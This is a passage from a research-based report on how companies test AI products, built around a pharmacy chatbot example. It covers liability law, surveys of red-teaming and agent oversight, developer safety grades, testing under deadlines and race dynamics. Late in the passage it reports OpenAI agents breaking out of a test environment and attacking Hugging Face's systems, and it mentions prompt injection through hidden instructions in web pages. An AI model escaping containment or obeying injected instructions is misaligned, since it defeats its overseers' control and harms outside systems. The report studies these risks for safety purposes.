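The third row is the hardest to settle. EU law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. An assistant that repeats a leaflet may not meet that definition, but one that combines a child's weight with their prescriptions to recommend a dose may. According to an estimate quoted by RAPS, an association for people who work in medical regulation, the AI Act's high-risk category starts at roughly Class IIa, the second-lowest of the main device risk classes. The device rules already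 apply, so the delay to 2028 wouldn't leave a dose calculator unregulated.

The chain can't change the answer with a disclaimer alone. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on its advertising, so a poster that invites parents to "ask what dose your child needs" would count against a claim that the assistant only reads out leaflets.

The overdose trigger wouldn't make the assistant high-risk just because it is meant to prevent harm. The high-risk rules apply to a safety component only if it is part of a regulated product or helps run critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the water supply, and an ordinary shopping website is neither. If the trigger also decided which customers should get emergency care first, the chain would need legal advice on the fourth row.

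### When a chatbot's mistake costs a customer money

Companies can also be liable for harm under much older law. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the trip, and Air Canada refused to give Moffatt a refund.

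Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this argument, which it said amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to think one page was more accurate than another. The tribunal awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

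The decision against Air Canada does not bind other courts, and the sum was small, but its reasoning suggests that the pharmacy couldn't blame the assistant for a wrong dose or point to a correct leaflet elsewhere on the site as a defense. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. The pharmacy's records of its tests and accepted risks could help it show that it took reasonable care, or help a customer show that it knew about a fault and launched anyway.

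### Should companies pay even when they were careful?

Under strict liability, an injured customer doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Suppose an extra check on doses would cost the company $300,000 a year and prevent one injury a year that costs a family $1 million. Under a negligence rule, a court should find the company negligent for leaving out the check, but only if the family discovers that the check was possible and can prove what it would have achieved. Under strict liability, the company pays for the injury whether or not the family can prove this. The company can compare the two costs itself, using information that the family would struggle to obtain.

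The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that a careful company liable only for negligence has too little reason to limit how much of a risky activity it does, because it doesn't pay for accidents that happen despite its care. Even if the pharmacy has checked its dose answers as well as anyone could, it might still be better to leave children's doses to its pharmacists. Under strict liability, the pharmacy would have to pay for any remaining injuries, so it would take them into account when deciding.

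However, strict liability would make the company pay for all the harm while it receives only part of the benefit. If the assistant prevents ten poisonings and causes one, nobody pays the chain for the ten, so the chain might close a service that saves lives. Customers would still have to prove that the wrong answer caused the injury, which is difficult if a parent may have misread the dosing syringe. Strict liability also doesn't settle how the chain and the model developer should split the damages.

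The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Courts can presume a defect in some cases, such as when a company withholds evidence it must disclose.

It is less clear whether a chatbot's wrong answer is a defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. Under the new directive, information is also not a product. The pharmacy could argue that a wrong dose is only information, while the parent could reply that software that miscalculates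 doses is defective. The parent has the better argument when the assistant works out the dose itself, because the error then comes from how the product works.

Strict liability is easiest to justify for injuries like this one, where the company can test for the error but the customer can't see it. It is less useful when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. A start-up with $2 million can lose no more than that, whether its assistant injures three people or three hundred, unless the law also requires it to buy insurance.

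## How many companies do this work?

Few laws yet require companies to test AI products before launch, and no public register lists the companies that do. Researchers have instead looked for evidence of this work in what people say about their jobs, what companies publish, and what programmers put in their code.

Each kind of evidence can miss work that a company has done. Suppose the pharmacy chain has written an FMEA and tested its overdose trigger on 1,000 messages, but has published nothing. A survey would detect this work only if it reached someone at the chain who knew about it. A researcher reading the chain's website would find nothing about it, and nobody outside the chain could inspect the assistant's code.

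### What people in product teams say

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 303 people in product roles. About half were product managers, who decide what a team builds next and prepare it for launch. Most of the others worked in marketing, design or engineering. The table shows some of the practices respondents reported.

| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
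| Protecting private data | 46.9% |
| Taking training in responsible AI | 42.6% |
| Asking about the limits of the data or model | 38.3% |
| Testing for bias | 30.0% |
| Auditing AI tools | 25.4% |
| Adversarial testing, including red teaming | 14.2% |
| None that they knew of | 19.8% |

The 14.2% represents 43 people, not a share of companies. The survey asked what people do "when using gen AI tools", so some who reported no testing may only use ChatGPT to write emails and have no product to red team. Others may work at companies where a separate team does the testing without their knowledge. Both groups would make the figure too low, while people who exaggerate their own diligence would make it too high.

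Testing was more common at companies whose leaders had expressed a commitment to responsible AI and at companies with policies on generative AI. Where leaders had expressed that commitment, the odds of each practice (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 1.94 to 4.42 times as high. Where companies had policies on generative AI, the odds ranged from 2.20 times as high for audits to 14.44 times as high for adversarial testing. Smith and colleagues write that certain practices were up to fourteen times more likely under such conditions, but their figures compare odds rather than probabilities.

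An odds ratio of 14.44 can mean that the share of people who test is much less than 14.44 times as high. If 5% of people without a policy did adversarial testing, their odds of testing would be 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 14.44 gives about 76 to 100, so 43% of people with a policy would test, which is less than nine times the share without one.

The survey also can't show that policies cause testing. A company that already has a red team may be more likely to write a policy, and an employee who takes an interest in safety may be more likely to know about both. The researchers adjusted for company size and industry, but that doesn't remove either problem. They suggest that companies may introduce policies and adversarial testing as parts of one plan. A company that writes a policy would still have to find testers and give them time.

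The researchers also interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, who gave reasons why the time is hard to find. One, whom they call Jae, said promotions and rewards "are very tied to shipping stuff", so a manager who can't launch a product can't get promoted. Jae also said many people don't know what to test, or how the AI feature they are launching could harm anyone. Another manager trusted that colleagues had already approved the tools the team was using.

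That trust is dangerous if everyone shares it. The pharmacy's project manager may assume the chief pharmacist has checked the answers about children's doses, while the chief pharmacist assumes the programmers have. The interview study, which Google funded, can't show how common this is, because the researchers found participants partly through one large technology company and through referrals.

### How teams check agents already in use

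People who run agents with real users describe a different set of checks. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people responsible for 86 agents in full or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the 31 respondents who said how they check their agents' work, 74% relied on people and 52% used another language model, often alongside people. With so few answers, the true share relying on people could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%, even if the 31 had been a random sample.

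Many teams also limit what their agents can do on their own. In 68% of the 60 systems for which people answered the question, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. One team's agent investigates faults in running software and writes reports for engineers, but can't change the software itself. This limits the damage from an unforeseen mistake, provided the engineers read the reports carefully.

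Formal tests were less common. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of tasks with known correct answers, such as the pharmacy's 1,000 overdose messages. They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring, and comparing versions of the agent in live use. Some had good reasons, since building a test set can take months of experts' time, and an AI insurance agent's mistake may show up only later, as a financial loss or a delay in approving a patient's treatment. But a team that relies mainly on live use finds its failures after they have reached people.

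In the survey, 38% of respondents named technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority in development, while 17% named compliance with rules and 3% named governance. The share of teams that care about harm could be larger than the last two figures combined, because a pharmacy assistant that reliably gives the right dose is also a safer one. However, reliability on ordinary requests doesn't protect against attackers, and the interviewed teams said they put quality and correctness ahead of security. Of the agents in the survey, 69% retrieved confidential data.

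Pan and colleagues' results probably describe the more careful or successful teams. The researchers recruited people at industry events and through their own professional networks. They studied only agents that had reached users, so a team that gave up on its agent after a bad failure would not appear.

### What companies publish

Public documents give a bleaker picture. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for information about 30 prominent general-purpose agents as of 31 December 2025, including chatbots with tools, browsers that act for the user, and platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

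The researchers found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 of the 30, no information about outside testing for 23, and no documented guardrails for nine. Only Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex had documented outside testing. Some companies publish little detail about their testing. For example, HubSpot, which sells marketing software, reports that a security firm tried to break into its Breeze agents, but gives neither the method nor the results.

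A blank entry doesn't prove that nobody did the work. The index uses "None found" where the researchers saw no public information and "None" where they confirmed that something was absent. They did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but fewer than a quarter replied and only four made substantive comments.

Companies may keep safety results private because publishing them would help attackers or customers who sue. They also publish little about what their agents can do. Companies had published ability test scores for nine agents and safety results for five, so the shortage of safety results may partly reflect general secrecy rather than neglect of safety.

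The platforms for building agents matter most to a company like the pharmacy chain. Seven of the 13 in the index describe guardrails customers can set up but don't mention an isolated workspace. If the chain built its assistant on one of these, it would have to choose and test the guardrails itself. It also couldn't rely on the model developer's safety report, which wouldn't cover the ordering tool. Staufer and colleagues found only four agents with a safety report on the agent itself, not just the model inside it.

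#### Grades for the largest developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine large model developers on their safety practices. Seven experts read public material and the companies' survey answers, with a cut-off of 3 June 2026. They considered 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute then averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports which companies answered the survey.

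| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for risk assessment | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

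The four companies that didn't answer have the four lowest scores. Reviewers can't give credit for work they never hear about, so not answering may have lowered these companies' scores. That is unlikely to be the only reason for the low scores, since Z.ai answered and scored only 0.01 more than Alibaba.

The grades also depend on who gives them. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the individual grades are confidential. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. One of the six areas is existential safety, which has little to do with whether a pharmacy's AI assistant gives the right dose. A developer's overall grade is therefore a poor basis for a product company's choice of model.

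The reviewers' comments on release decisions are more useful. The reviewers want OpenAI's leadership to lose its power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and they could not tell who at Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The grades have a June cut-off, so they don't reflect OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September or Anthropic's pause in November.

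Mistral objected that the index penalises open models like its own. It publishes its models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so other companies can run and adapt the models themselves. Mistral told Axios that these companies can add the safety controls their setting requires, and that outsiders can scrutinise an open model. In August 2026, Mistral (2026) also released Shieldstral, an open safety classifier that a product company could use as a filter.

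Mistral is right that many guardrails, such as the pharmacy's overdose trigger, belong in the product. But that doesn't excuse its F for risk assessment, because a developer can test a model for dangerous abilities and publish the results whether or not it publishes the weights. Testing before release arguably matters more for an open model, since Mistral can't withdraw a copy somebody has already downloaded.

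### What the code contains

Some of the work that companies don't write about is visible in their code. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 public agent projects on GitHub, including smaller projects and large companies' products such as OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

Most projects (137, or 87%) had ordinary software tests. Fewer (95, or 61%) had tests for sensitive actions, which check, for example, whether the agent stays off forbidden websites or avoids destructive commands. Only eight (5%) had tests in which someone tries to manipulate the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page.

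Safeguards were more common than tests of them. In 148 projects the agent could run commands on a computer, and 137 of these had some form of approval or authorisation. Only 95 projects had any safety tests, so at least 42 had such a control but no safety tests. A programmer who broke the control by accident might not find out until the agent did something without permission.

Even a well-tested project can have gaps. The programmers of Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, test that it can't open blocked sites and that passwords don't reach the model. Dai and colleagues found no test in which a web page tries to mislead the agent. They also found that 152 projects offered several ways to perform similar actions, so a control on one might not cover another. Railway had this problem when its 48-hour delay applied to deletions made on its website but not to those made through its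 API.

These counts show that a test exists, not that it works or that anyone runs it. They leave out tests that companies keep outside the public code and protections on their own servers. The researchers developed their categories as they went along and did not measure how often they agreed, so another team might have reached somewhat different counts.

### Why the figures don't give a single answer

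The studies measure different things, even where their results look similar.

| Source | What it measures | A result about testing | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | What people say they do | 14.2% of 303 people reported adversarial testing | Work by other teams at the same company |
| Pan and colleagues | What people say about agents in use | 15 of 20 teams had no fixed test set | Teams outside the researchers' networks |
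| Staufer and colleagues | What companies publish | 3 of 30 agents had documented outside testing | Private tests |
| Future of Life Institute | Experts' view of published material and survey answers | No developer got more than C+ for risk assessment | Private tests, and products built on the models |
| Dai and colleagues | What public code contains | 8 of 157 projects had tests for manipulation | Tests stored elsewhere, and whether the tests work |

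Both the survey and the code suggest that few teams deliberately try to make their products fail. Averaging the 14.2% and the 5% would make no sense, because one is a share of people and the other a share of software projects. But the two sources have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence than either figure alone.

None of these results shows how many companies carry out an FMEA or STPA before launch. There is also little evidence about shops, banks and clinics that add an assistant to their websites. Only about 17 of the 303 people in the product survey worked in healthcare, and the agent index leaves out products built for a single field, such as the pharmacy's assistant.

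A better study would take a random sample of companies with AI products and ask each for its list of possible failures, its release thresholds and the dates it set them. Outside auditors could see such records at the largest developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire safety auditors. The deadline doesn't apply to companies that only build products on those models, so the pharmacy chain could still launch its assistant without showing its tests to anyone.

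## Does faster deployment reduce safety work?

If nobody outside a company sees its tests, managers can shorten them to launch sooner. Suppose the pharmacy chain plans to launch its assistant in June, but its managers move the launch to April after a rival announces one for that month. To save time, the team drops the overdose messages in Polish from its tests. In May, a customer writes in Polish that they have swallowed a whole box of tablets, and the trigger does not activate.

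This story combines the claims that short deadlines reduce testing, that less testing causes more harm, and that competition causes short deadlines. Any one of them could be false while the others are true. The team might have automated its tests and kept the Polish messages despite the earlier date. The trigger might have caught every Polish test message and still missed the customer's. Or the managers might have chosen April because their bonuses depended on it, regardless of what the rival did.

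### What people in AI companies report

The broadest evidence about deadlines and testing comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who build or check AI in companies. "Responsible AI" covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety, so many of the studies concern harms such as biased decisions rather than safety failures such as wrong doses.

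More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give safety work a lower priority than other AI development. Product teams usually set the timetable and budget, and the people who check for problems have to work within them. In two of the recent studies, participants said unreasonable time limits had restricted them to superficial checks for bias. Others described resistance from senior managers whenever the work would cost money or delay a launch.

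Short timetables make it hard to involve outside experts. Two studies describe teams that wanted specialists to help evaluate a model but couldn't get them because schedules did not match and the budget was too small. For example, a pharmacy launching an AI product in two weeks can't consult the only available expert on children's medicines if that person isn't free for three weeks.

Start-ups face more pressure than large technology companies. Their staff recognise the value of checking a model for bias, but a company that may run out of money in six months has little time for it, and few start-ups have a team dedicated to it.

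The figure of 120 is the number of studies that mention the problem, not the share of companies that have it. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and people asked about obstacles will usually name some. Lack of time is also easier to admit to than lack of skill. More time would not help much if a team doesn't know what to test, and Deng and colleagues found that more than 120 studies also report gaps in expertise and training.

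But the review also contains evidence suggesting that safety work grew while companies were releasing models faster. In studies from before 2023, many participants had never tested a model for fairness, and those who had often did so on their own initiative. In later studies, many participants describe established procedures, specialised jobs and internal policies. Safety work per release could still have shrunk. For example, a team that doubles its testing hours but launches four times as often spends half as long testing for each launch.

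Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments, and most looked at older kinds of AI rather than the generative models behind today's chatbots. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to generative models. They name OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies researchers should study next.

### Six months for GPT-4, days for later models

*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarizes an April 2025 report by the Financial Times. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate OpenAI's models. They described the tests as less thorough, with fewer people and less money behind them. Testers of GPT-4 had been given six months, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The word "reckless" in that title comes from a current tester.

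The report also questioned what OpenAI was testing. The company had committed to checking whether somebody could make a model more dangerous through fine-tuning, which is extra training on chosen examples, such as texts about biological weapons. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former employee also criticised the company for testing unfinished versions of models instead of the versions it released.

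OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that the unfinished versions were nearly identical to the final ones. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems at the time, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI has said that outside testers also received the final candidates for o3, the model due for release that April.

Automation could explain at least part of the reduction. A computer can ask and grade 10,000 test questions overnight, which would take people weeks. But some discoveries take time because somebody has to think of the right question. Windows Central cites a person with knowledge of the GPT-4 tests who said that testers found dangerous capabilities only after two months.

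If a hidden failure has a 1 in 60 chance of being found on any day of testing, testers have about a 95% chance of finding it in six months, but only an 11% chance in a week. To have the same 95% chance in a week, they would need to work about 26 times as fast. That is plausible for a failure that a standard set of questions can expose, but much less plausible for one that is found only when a biologist notices something odd in an answer and spends several days following it up.

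Outsiders sometimes get more time. Transluce's staff, for example, have six weeks inside OpenAI, but they are examining several models, so the six weeks are not directly comparable with the days before a single launch.

Windows Central also cites a 2024 report that OpenAI sent out invitations to GPT-4o's launch party before its safety team had run the tests. This suggests that OpenAI had set the date before it had the results, whereas a release gate is supposed to make a company wait for the results before it decides. The invitations don't prove that the tests were poor, since OpenAI could still have cancelled the party.

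#### Automated reviews at Meta

Meta has tried to save time on reviews as well as tests. In May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of risk assessments for changes to products such as Instagram and WhatsApp. Human reviewers had previously checked whether new features could violate users' privacy or harm children. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues.

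If the system works that way, it could improve safety, because reviewers who no longer read hundreds of trivial changes have more time for the serious ones. But it is hard to decide which changes are trivial. At the pharmacy, a seemingly harmless new greeting such as "Ask me anything about your child's medicine" would lead many more parents to ask about doses, and a program that examined only the wording might approve it without telling a pharmacist.

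### Drug approvals before a deadline

Shorter tests matter to customers only if they let more harmful failures through. Drug regulation offers a comparison, because US records show when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved each drug and which drugs later proved dangerous. Under agreements dating from 1992, drug companies pay fees that help fund the reviews, and the FDA works to deadlines. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new applications within ten months.

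Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and two colleagues compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that they published their results in March 2008 and that Carpenter issued corrected figures in July, after the FDA pointed out mistakes.

| Drugs approved from 1993 to 2005 | Number in the corrected study | Severe safety problems, original study | Severe safety problems, corrected study |
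|---|---|---|---|
| Shortly before a deadline | 88 | 14% | 15% |
| At other times | 226 | 3% | 5% |

A drug counted as having a severe problem if it later received the FDA's strongest warning or left the market. In the corrected figures, this happened three times as often to drugs approved near a deadline. But the percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few disputed warnings can change the result considerably. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings and said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records.

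In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) covered a longer period, counted safety alerts as well, and again found more problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Based on records of the FDA's expert committees, they suggested that deadlines do the most harm to the last stage of a review, when officials settle the warnings on the label and plan how to manage the remaining risks. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, found clear errors in this data set too. After they corrected them and allowed for other explanations, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so each side was defending its own work.

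*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found a similar pattern around deadlines that no law sets. About 20% of drug approvals come in December, compared with the 8% or so expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. The study linked such surges to more adverse effects, especially for the drugs that regulators had rushed most. Cohen, Gurun and Li think that officials try to finish pending reviews before the holidays and review less strictly. This makes it more plausible that time pressure weakens safety review, though the dispute over the official deadlines remains unsettled.

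The danger seems to lie in reaching a deadline with questions still open. None of these studies shows that quick decisions are dangerous in themselves, and a drug that the FDA approves in month four gets a faster decision than one it approves just before a ten-month deadline. For the pharmacy, a sensible precaution would be a rule that automatically postpones the launch if a question about a serious failure is still unanswered three days beforehand.

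The comparison has limits. Unlike FDA officials, the pharmacy's managers judge their own product and profit from its launch, which should make them more likely to give in to a deadline. But the chain can switch off a faulty assistant within minutes, faster than a regulator can recall tablets. A count of safety problems also leaves out the benefits of deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues accept that faster approval could do more good than harm overall, since patients get useful drugs sooner.

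More testing time also helps only if the company acts on what it learns. OpenAI's testers had already noticed something wrong with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, so another week of the same tests might not have stopped the release.

### Software teams that are both fast and reliable

The best evidence against a conflict between speed and safety comes from ordinary software. DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams about how they work, has reported since 2015 that the best teams do well on both speed and stability, while the worst do poorly on both. Harvey writes in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics* that the two "are not tradeoffs".

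DORA measures speed by how often a team releases changes, how long a finished change takes to reach users, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release. It measures instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned fixes after an incident. Harvey attributes the pattern to fast teams making small changes, which are easier to understand and undo. If the pharmacy changes one instruction and the assistant starts to refuse questions about doses, the team knows which change to check. It would have to work out which change caused the refusals if it had changed the model, the instructions and the filter together.

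Recent results are less reassuring. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) describes a survey of nearly 5,000 technology workers. Teams whose programmers used AI more released more software, but their releases were less stable. AI lets programmers write changes faster, and without good automated tests the extra changes cause more failures. Harvey told TechTarget (2025) that under constant pressure to move faster, "stability kind of comes second". These findings concern AI as a programming tool, not as a product, but they suggest that teams stay fast and reliable only while their checks keep up with their changes.

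#### Comparing teams

A manager can't predict what will happen if one team skips its tests by comparing different teams. Suppose an expert team releases every working day and 2% of its releases fail, while a struggling team releases once a month and 10% fail. The faster team is also more reliable, but it is fast because it has good automated tests. If its manager removed those tests to save an hour a day, its failure rate would probably rise.

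A team with a lower failure rate can still have more failures in total if it releases more often. The expert team has five failures across its 250 releases a year, while the struggling team has about one failure a year. That trade-off may be worthwhile if each failure takes a delivery page offline for ten minutes, but not if each failure gives a child the wrong dose.

#### Harms that nobody notices at once

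DORA's measures work best for failures that somebody notices quickly. A release counts as failed if it needs immediate intervention, such as a rollback. Suppose the pharmacy makes 200 changes in a year. Four crash the website, and ten make the assistant slightly worse at answering questions about children's doses. The team repairs the crashes but never notices the worse answers, so it records a failure rate of 2% when the true rate is 7%.

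The answers are also self-reported. DORA's *Survey Questions* covers how long a team takes to restore a service after a bad release and how well its product protects users' information, but not whether the product has hurt anyone. A team that has never checked for wrong doses could honestly rate itself highly.

DORA's results therefore apply well to crashes, slow pages and broken buttons. They may also apply to some AI failures that software can detect, such as an order placed against a cancelled prescription. They are weak evidence about wrong advice, because the customer and the company may never recognise it as wrong.

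A company could measure the effect of speed more directly. It could take 60 similar changes to an AI product, pick 30 at random, and give their teams two more weeks to test them. Specialists who did not know which changes had received the extra time would then read a sample of conversations from after each release and count the harmful answers. Picking at random would keep other differences between careful and careless teams from skewing the comparison. Serious failures might still be too rare to appear in 60 changes, so the company would have to count minor ones as well.

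### Does competition set the deadline?

The people who spoke to the Financial Times believed OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. They may be right, but deadlines also come from inside companies. Product managers whose promotions depend on launches have a reason to hurry even if their company has no competitors.

The best-known argument that competition reduces safety is mathematical. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race to build the first very powerful AI, though they say the model can apply to other races in which the winner gains a large advantage.

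Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its product succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

For each team, its own success is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

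#### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, and one leads by 0.3. With an enmity of 1, the highest safety level the leader can choose without letting the other firm win is 0.3. If it chose 0.4, the other firm could win with a safety level just below 0.1, and would do so because it prefers a small chance of success to none. The leader therefore chooses 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

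With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6 with the same lead. To win, the other firm would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which would give it less than a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, or 0.3 on average, so it gains nothing by cutting its safety to win. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

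| Lead | Safety level at enmity 1 | At enmity 0.5 | At enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A closer or more hostile race leaves less room for safety, and additional competitors usually make a disaster more likely. In a model where capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, all teams know each other's capabilities, and enmity is 1, the average chance of a disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

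Information about capabilities can also increase the danger. If neither of two teams knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of a disaster falls from 67% to 50%. A team that can't see a rival close behind has less reason to drop its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers effectively lacked this information, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies can now compare their models on public tests within hours of a release.

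#### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that precautions slow a team down, so it can't be evidence that they do. Some precautions take almost no time. The pharmacy's automated tests may even speed up its work, because the programmers find a mistake the same day instead of a month later. The model is a much better fit for precautions such as a three-week review by specialists.

It also assumes that one team wins everything. A pharmacy that releases its AI assistant two months after a rival will still have most of its customers. The race between the largest model developers may be closer to this assumption, but several of them sell competing products at the same time, so the first to release does not take the whole market.

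Most importantly, a firm in the model suffers no more from a disaster it caused than from one its rival caused. Real companies that cause a disaster can lose customers, lawsuits or permission to operate. If a firm that causes a disaster also incurs a penalty as large as the prize for winning, the leader's safety level rises from 0.3 to 0.8, given a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1. To overtake the leader, the other firm would have to lower its own safety level below 0.5, where it would be more likely to incur the penalty than to win the prize.

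The penalty works only if somebody enforces it. If victims could trace just one disaster in ten to the firm responsible, the expected penalty would be a tenth as large, and the leader's safety level would be only about 0.39.

AI failures vary in how much they hurt the company responsible. Cruise's crash happened in public view, and the company stopped its driverless service across the United States within weeks. Air Canada had to pay one customer about 650 Canadian dollars, which is too little to change a large airline's launch dates. If a pharmacy's AI assistant gets a dose wrong and nobody traces the error to it, the pharmacy loses nothing. Competition will therefore probably harm safety most where failures are hard to see.

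The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed support the idea that outside pressure can lead companies to do more safety work. Teams put more effort into explaining their models' decisions after customers asked them to, and companies wrote policies and assigned staff because they expected regulation, sometimes before any rule applied. Deng and colleagues warn that such measures can become paperwork that changes no decisions. Drug regulation shows that commercial pressure can also return through the review process. The FDA can refuse a drug however eager its maker is to be first, but the companies that pay for the reviews also negotiated the deadlines for them.

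#### What early release earns

Developers have a reason to race only if releasing faster benefits them. *Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) examines whether it does for free AI models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and adapt one another's. The study follows 66,935 adapted versions of popular models from 2024, all published within a year of the original.

Later versions received fewer "likes" from other users. Among versions with similar numbers of downloads, waiting another 100 days was associated with roughly 10% fewer likes. Having twice as many competing versions in the same week was associated with 4% to 5% fewer. The link between lateness and fewer likes appeared in 11 of the 12 months of data.

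Part of this penalty may arise because the researchers recorded all the like counts on one day in February 2026, so earlier versions had more time to gather likes. Comparing versions with similar downloads reduces this advantage but may not remove it.

Likes also measure popularity rather than safety. Liu and colleagues use them as a stand-in for quality, but acknowledge that they did not test how well or how safely the models worked. An untested version published on the second day could get more likes than a carefully tested one published two months later. The study therefore suggests a motive to hurry, but does not show that anyone skipped a safety test because of it.

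Hill and Stein's 2025 study of structural biology, which inspired the one on Hugging Face, did measure quality. Biologists compete to be first to publish a molecule's structure, and others can check objectively how well it fits the data. According to Liu and colleagues, the most promising molecules attracted more competing teams, who finished sooner and produced worse structures. This is stronger evidence that competition can shorten work and lower its quality. But a biologist earns credit mainly for being first, while a pharmacy also has to keep its customers, so the effect could be weaker for products.

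### What the delays of 2026 changed

In 2026, two leading developers deliberately slowed parts of their work, which offers a chance to see whether more time leads to more safety work. That summer, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models in response, according to Fortune (2026). At the end of November, Anthropic announced a delay to training and a pause in releases.

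OpenAI changed its practices afterwards. In September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and its rules from November require a safety review before employees can use a new model. But the attack itself gave the company a strong reason to change its rules, and it might have done so without pausing any training. The pause also didn't stop its other launches. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra only weeks after the attack, despite the model's Critical rating for hacking ability.

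Anthropic's delay is too recent to judge, since by early December it could have produced little beyond plans.

A delay gives developers time for safety work, but they may use it for other things. If the pharmacy postponed its launch by six weeks and its programmers used the time to add a travel vaccine feature, the product would have more ways to fail and no additional testing. If they instead improved the overdose trigger, they could report the result, for example that misses had fallen from 12 to 6 per 1,000. After a pause, developers could similarly publish how many people worked on safety during it, which failures they found, and how the model's test results changed.

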